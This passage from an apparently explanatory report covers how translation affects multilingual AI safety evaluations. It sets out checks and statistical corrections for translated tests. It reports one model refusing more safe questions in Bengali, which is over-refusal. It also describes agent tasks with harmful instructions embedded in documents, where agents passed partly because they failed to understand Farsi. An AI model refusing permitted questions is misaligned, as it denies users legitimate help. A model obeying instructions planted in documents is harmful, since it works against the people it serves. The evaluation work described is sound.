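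The errors described so far mostly make a model look less safe outside English, but poor language ability can make it look safer. A model that misunderstands a harmful request and writes something irrelevant gets the same "not harmful" label as one that refuses. The Telugu annotator in the first joint exercise noticed that many of the answers labelled harmless had nothing to do with the question.

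Nawal and colleagues tested four small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. This drop is weak evidence of better safety, because refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers while failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, the models could explain the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages.

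The team then excluded requests for copyrighted text and divided the rest by whether the models had understood them. For the understood requests, the harmful share was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the four languages. For the others, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the four languages, so the apparent gain in safety came from requests that the models hadn't understood.

They also had GPT-5.4-mini sort the answers that GPT-4o had labelled not harmful:

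| Language of the request | Small open models: refusals (%) | Small open models: failed answers (%) | Commercial models: refusals (%) | Commercial models: failed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 23.8 | 90.9 | 5.5 |
| Chinese | 60.8 | 37.5 | 81.6 | 12.9 |
| Hindi | 47.9 | 49.6 | 92.2 | 4.5 |
| Swahili | 43.6 | 54.2 | 82.4 | 12.0 |
| Haitian Creole | 42.1 | 54.2 | 85.5 | 10.0 |
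| Igbo | 27.3 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 27.8 |
| Lao | 23.3 | 71.2 | 88.2 | 8.2 |

(GPT-5.4-mini considered the remaining answers at least partly harmful.)

No human checked this sorting, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between English and Igbo in the small models is too large to dismiss. The problem is smaller in the commercial models. The share of their answers that were harmful rose from 46.5% in English to an average of 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages, and most of their harmless answers were real refusals.

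A real refusal can be a sign of confusion rather than recognition of harm. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 18.9% of a set of manipulatively worded harmful prompts in English and 60.0% in Bengali. It also refused 6.4% of safe questions in English and 23.7% in Bengali. Because the model refused more of both harmful and safe prompts in Bengali, its higher refusal rate on the harmful ones is poor evidence that it recognises harm better in that language.

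The same confusion can raise an agent's safety score. In some of Seah and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to read a document that contained a harmful instruction, and it passed if it ignored that instruction. An agent that can't follow instructions in Farsi will often pass. On the tasks about sensitive information, one model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. That is only about six of 79 tasks, but tools also failed more often in Farsi, and agents that began harmful tasks often finished them in English but only partly in Farsi. The Farsi team therefore expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

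## Checking, correcting and reporting a translated evaluation

An evaluator who has to translate can still find many errors, repair some, and measure how far the rest could have moved the result. It makes sense to start with the fastest checks, because a script finds an empty answer option in seconds, while a bilingual reader needs minutes for each item. No single check finds every error, so a claim about a gap between languages needs several.

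### Checks on the translated text

Before translating, the evaluator saves the original texts, gives each item an identifier, and records the translation system's exact version, settings and prompt (and the date, for a hosted service). Without these records, the evaluator cannot later retranslate a single faulty item or distinguish a change in the model being evaluated from a change in the translation system.

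A script can then compare every translation with its source:

- Numbers: the same figures appear in both, after allowing for local separators and numerals.
- Negations: if the English contains "not", "never" or "except", the translation contains a negative form too.
- Answer options: there are as many as in the original, none is empty, no two are identical, and the correct one is in the same position.
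- Script and language: the text is in the right language, with no leftover English.

These checks catch gross failures. Kreutzer and colleagues found that NLLB-200's output contained markers for unknown words, and that Aya Expanse 32B often answered a prompt instead of translating it until they told it to return only the translation. Comparing the lengths of source and translation would expose many such answers. *Recovered in Translation* describes a subtler error in an existing Ukrainian version of MMLU, where the answer "Only I", meaning only statement I, became "only me". Checking that the translation keeps Roman numerals would catch this error.

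A script misses any error it has no rule for, such as the MGSM problem in which Tuesday became Thursday. Negations are especially hard to check. Swahili builds the negative into the verb (*anataka* means "she wants" and *hataki* "she doesn't want"), so a script can't find it by searching for a separate word. Even a good rule can't confirm that the negative is attached to the right verb.

Next, the evaluator ranks the items by quality estimation score, separately for each language because the scores aren't comparable across languages. Bilingual readers start with the lowest-scoring items. They see many garbled items early this way, but the ranking misses fluent translations with the wrong meaning. It can also place long items lower just because they are long, so ranking items among others of similar length is safer.

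The readers also need a random sample, because the lowest-ranked items say nothing about the error rate of the whole test. Suppose they find errors in 10 of 100 randomly chosen items. The Wilson formula, a standard way to put an interval around a percentage, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an audit of 100 translated items finds 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 5.5% to 17.4%. Auditing 400 items and finding 40 errors would narrow it to 7–13%. If one language had 10 errors in 100 items and another had 16, the audit wouldn't show that the second translation was worse.

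An audit catches changes of meaning that scripts and metrics don't detect, but a sample can easily miss rare, serious errors. If 1% of the items have their meaning reversed, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Questionnaires about values are often short enough that readers should check every item.

### The audit of EU20

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) applied automatic checks to all of DeepL's translations in EU20. The correct answer was always in the right position. The worst structural problem was missing text in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Of its 10,042 questions, 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, and 257 of those had them in two or more. The options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL seems to have had trouble translating.

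Thellmann and colleagues also found two mistakes that no measure of translation quality would detect. Evaluators often put a few solved examples in the prompt. In the translated HellaSwag, those examples came from the test questions themselves, so the prompt could occasionally include the answer to the question being asked. They calculated that this could raise a score by at most 0.08 points. In ARC, the translated examples mixed easy and hard questions, while the English version kept them separate, which makes comparisons with English less exact.

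To repair the tests, they retranslated only the empty or broken parts, left everything else unchanged, and logged each edit. They then scored the translations with xCOMET-XXL, without references, and had three language models mark errors (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large):

| Test | Items with missing text, per 10,000 | Median quality estimate, lowest to highest language | Items that most of the three models judged free of errors (%) |
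|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 15 | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6 |
| MMLU | 24 | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 2 | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7 |
| HellaSwag | 52 | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3 |

HellaSwag is last in all three columns, and ARC is first in the other two columns of quality scores. The tests differed more than the languages did, so an evaluator with little money for human review would do better to spend it on HellaSwag in every language than on every test in Latvian, the language with the lowest scores. HellaSwag's length may explain part of its low quality estimate. Its translations have a median of 112 to 183 words, depending on the language, compared with 27 to 44 for ARC, and longer translations scored lower in all five tests. But length doesn't explain the empty options, and most of the meaning errors that the models agreed on in HellaSwag were serious.

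The last column probably makes the translations look better than they are. In the comparison with professional translators described earlier, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large and a Llama 4 model each found fewer than a fifth of the errors the translators marked, so an item that two of the three pass may still be wrong.

Quality estimation scores can't show whether human editing has improved a translation. On MMLU, xCOMET-XXL scored DeepL's unedited translations above those of Global MMLU, which combines Google Translate with human editing, in all five languages compared. In Romanian, the median scores were 0.93 for DeepL and 0.88 for Global MMLU. DeepL's translations may really be better, since *Recovered in Translation* reports that people had corrected only about 20% of Global MMLU's machine-translated texts. Or the metric may give DeepL's phrasing higher scores even where the translation is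 no better. The scores can't show which explanation is right. Thellmann and colleagues recommend using their checks to decide what human reviewers should look at first, and the evidence supports that use.

### Repairing the translations

*Recovered in Translation* offers a fully automatic way to retranslate a test. Both of its main methods begin with a language model writing several translations of each item, usually five.

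In *Universal Self-Improvement*, the model reads all five candidate translations and combines their best parts into a new one, which takes six calls to the model per item. In *Translation Ranking*, or T-RANK, the model ranks the five candidates in five rounds, then corrects the winner while looking at the others, which takes 11 calls. The candidates change position each round because the model favours some positions. In the Ukrainian MMLU, candidates in second position received an average rank of 2.06, and those in fifth position 3.93. Rotation gives every candidate a turn in the favoured position, but it doesn't make the model's rankings more accurate.

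Asking the model to check its own translation, a simpler method, did not help. On a Ukrainian test set, it lowered the COMET score slightly, from 0.827 to 0.821. Universal Self-Improvement raised the score to 0.843 and T-RANK raised it to 0.845, but simply picking the candidate the model scored highest also raised it to 0.843.

How the text goes into the translator can matter more than these small differences. Many earlier translations handled the question and its answer options separately, which can reveal the answer. In one item from Winogrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, people feared wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ___ was not ruined. In Ukrainian, "bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine, and the older translation used a neuter verb, so a model could pick "bed" from the grammar alone. The new version includes all the possible verb endings so that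 the verb doesn't reveal the answer.

The team retranslated four tests into eight languages of eastern and southern Europe. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the new Ukrainian MMLU translation to Global MMLU's for 8,750 of 14,042 questions and the older one for 2,016. Four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters also scored higher on the new versions on average:

| Test | Average gain over earlier translations (points) |
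|---|---|
| Winogrande | 3.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.35 |
| HellaSwag | 1.63 |
| MMLU | 0.94 |

*Recovered in Translation* treats the higher scores as further evidence of better translation. That is plausible for ARC and MMLU, where translation errors mostly lower scores. Higher scores are weaker evidence for Winogrande, because removing a grammatical clue should lower a score. Gemma 3 12B scored 3.9 points lower on the new Ukrainian Winogrande than on the old one, possibly because the new version lacks those clues.

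A more informative comparison is with an older set of Bulgarian translations made with the help of professional translators. Averaged over the four models, scores on the automatic versions were about 2.5 points higher for ARC and 1.7 higher for HellaSwag, but 2.5 lower for Winogrande and 0.8 lower for MMLU. The paper accepts that some tests still need human involvement. Winogrande is probably one of them, since a single word ending can decide the answer.

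#### Human post-editing

In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. *LangMark* (2025) compared language models with human linguists on this task, and even the model that made the most edits changed less than the linguists did. Some of the linguists' edits may have been matters of taste, and the models tested, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model has fixed everything a person would.

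There is little direct evidence on how much post-editing alone changes models' scores. The French and Telugu corrections by Kranti and colleagues don't isolate this effect, because they also fixed errors that didn't come from translation. An evaluator can measure it with little extra work by keeping the unedited translation and running the models on both versions. Kranti and colleagues argue that test makers should keep revising their tests and consider numbering each version, so that readers know which one produced a score.

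Editing should be equally thorough in every language. If professionals edit the Spanish questions and nobody edits the Swahili ones, this difference can widen the measured gap between the two languages.

### Checks on the result

Once the translations are as good as the budget allows, the evaluator can test how much the result still depends on them. The most useful test is to repeat the evaluation with a second translation system, preferably from a different developer.

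In a round-trip experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, the choice of translator changed which of two models led in Chinese, although the models, original prompts and judge stayed the same. Gemma2 9B led Aya Expanse 8B by 0.21 in win rate on the original prompts, though a lead of that size could have been chance. Gemma led by 0.19 after Google Translate had translated the prompts into English and back, but Aya led by 0.16 after NLLB-200 had done the same. Comparing two translators doesn't reveal errors they both make, such as the same wrong guess about whether a Swahili pronoun means "he" or "she".

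The evaluator should also score a few hundred answers in the original language. If these labels differ from the labels for the translated answers, the translator may have dropped something, such as a warning, or the scorer may be weak in Swahili. This check can't find faults in translated questions.

The last check is a control that translates English text. The team with the Swahili chatbot can translate the chatbot's English answers into Swahili and back, then run the classifier again. If the share labelled harmful rises from 40% to 45%, translation alone can produce a five-point difference. The team can also translate the English questions into Swahili and back, to see whether the chatbot answers the new versions differently.

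A round trip involves two translations, so it may exaggerate the effect. It may also understate the effect, because machine-made Swahili that follows English closely is easier to translate back into English than the chatbot's own Swahili. It also misses any error that translating back into English undoes. The five points are therefore only a rough indication of the size of the problem and should not be subtracted from the gap.

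### Items that behave oddly in one language

Models' answers can also reveal faulty questions. If models do worse in Swahili overall, nearly every question will be harder for them in Swahili, so a question is suspicious when it gets much harder than the others do.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such questions with a method from educational testing. They gave MGSM to 102 models and part of Global MMLU to 103, then fitted this equation in each language:

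Pr(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the EU20 regression. Difficulties from two languages aren't directly comparable, because each language has its own scale. To line the scales up, the team used *anchor items*, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. For every other question, the shift is roughly

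shift = (difficulty in Swahili − difficulty in English) − (the same difference for the anchor items)

The subtraction removes the general drop in performance and leaves the effect specific to the item. Survey researchers look for the same item-specific effect when they test whether a question's intercept differs between languages.

On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had a statistically significant shift from English, and the average size of the shift was 1.14. If a model's general ability in Swahili gave it a 62% chance of solving a problem, a shift of 1.14 towards greater difficulty would reduce that chance to 34%. On Global MMLU, 31.8% of items shifted, and Swahili had the highest share of shifted items, at 69%. Swahili also tied with Telugu for the highest share on MGSM, at 63%.

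Dhar and colleagues attribute these shifts to translation. Translation surely causes some of them, given the known errors in MGSM, but a shift doesn't prove that an item is faulty. A small model may fail a correctly translated question because it doesn't know the Swahili for "watermelon". All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might show fewer shifts. Scoring could also contribute, because a script that misreads French numbers makes some French items look harder than others.

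The method also can't detect when translation makes every question slightly harder, because the anchor items become harder too and the subtraction cancels the change. Item-level checks can therefore find unusual questions, but they can't show that a translation is good overall.

The results are best used to choose which items bilingual reviewers should read. Deleting every item that is unusually hard in Swahili would remove items that reveal real weaknesses along with badly translated ones, and it would shrink the gap between English and Swahili scores whether or not the translations were at fault. A team with too few models to fit the equation can do a rougher check by looking for questions with unusually large score drops. If models lose 15 points on average between English and Swahili but 60 on one question, someone should read that question.

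### Correcting for labelling errors

When native speakers have labelled a sample of the answers, the evaluator can correct the overall rate of harmful answers without fixing individual labels. This requires the pipeline's *sensitivity* (the share of harmful answers it labels harmful) and *specificity* (the share of harmless answers it labels harmless) for each language.

In a translate-then-score evaluation, native speakers should label the original answers, while the classifier labels the translations. Comparing the two sets of labels then shows the translator's mistakes as well as the classifier's. The speakers shouldn't see the classifier's labels while they work.

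The observed rate is made up of harmful answers that the pipeline catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

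*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 20% in two languages, and the pipeline works much better in one of them. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
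| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Observed rate | 0.95 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 19.8% | 0.70 × 20% + 0.03 × 80% = 16.4% |
| Corrected rate | (0.198 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 20% | (0.164 − 0.03) / 0.67 = 20% |
| 95% margin before correction | ±2.5 points | ±2.3 points |
| 95% margin after correction | ±3.2 points | ±5.9 points |

Without the correction, language B looks 3.4 points safer. With 1,000 answers in each language, that false gap would just count as statistically significant.

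The correction removes the gap but widens the margins, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* answers, *t* is the corrected rate, and *se* and *sp* are sensitivity and specificity. Native speakers have labelled *m₁* answers as harmful and *m₀* as harmless. The table assumes 100 of each per language. (Lee and colleagues recommend small adjustments to the interval for samples of this size.)

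With these numbers, the difference between the corrected rates has a margin of about ±6.7 points, so the evaluator could confirm only a fairly large gap. Collecting more chatbot answers would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave the margin for language B at ±4.8 points. More labels from native speakers would narrow that margin further, and they help most in the language where the pipeline is weakest. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the early estimates to decide whether to look for more harmful or more harmless examples.

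#### Where the correction fails

The evaluator needs to measure sensitivity and specificity separately in each language. If the evaluator used language A's figures for both, B would come out at 16.4%, and almost nothing would have changed. If the evaluator used B's figures for both, A would come out at 25.1%, and the false gap would grow from 3.4 to 5.1 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in comparisons between models. On a set of biology questions, the judges' error rates differed sharply between two models' answers. Applying one set of error rates to both models made the less accurate model look better, with apparent confidence. The error rates may therefore also need checking for each model. For example, the classifier might misclassify indirect refusals more often than blunt ones.

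The correction also fails when it is based on too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to AI systems that recommend products and films. For one film catalogue, the paper estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When that number is small, the division magnifies any mistake, so the pipeline has to be reasonably good. When it is zero, the pipeline does no better than chance and the formula is undefined. Fiedler found another method more stable with weak judges. It starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones. This works only if the labelled sample resembles the full set. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works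 if the labelled sample has a different share of harmful answers, provided the pipeline's error rates are the same in both.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this kind of error-rate correction carefully. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers and judged whether the comments in each pair made the same point. On 164 pairs with reference labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The researchers resampled both the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times so that the final interval included the uncertainty in both. They warn that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

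No correction of the labels can repair a mistranslated question, because a harmless answer to a vaguer request really is harmless.

### What to report

Readers can judge a translated evaluation only if they know how the translation could have affected it. Kreutzer and colleagues provide a general checklist for multilingual evaluations, covering prompts, statistical tests and released outputs. For a translated one, the report should include:

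- the translation system's version, settings and dates, with the original and translated texts wherever it is safe to publish them
- the version of the test, and how many items the evaluator repaired, dropped or could not translate
- for each language, the number of items that bilingual readers audited, the errors they found and the 95% interval
- scores for each language separately, before and after any correction, with the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of human labels behind them
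- results from the second translator, the original-language subset and the round-trip control, even if they disagree
- the exact prompts, the judge's version and the sampling settings

Sampling settings can change which model scores higher in a comparison. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B in Japanese at several temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's answers more random). Aya trailed by 10 points at temperature 0 and led by 42.6 points at temperature 1.

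An evaluator should not claim a gap between two languages if it disappears or changes direction when another adequate translator does the work.
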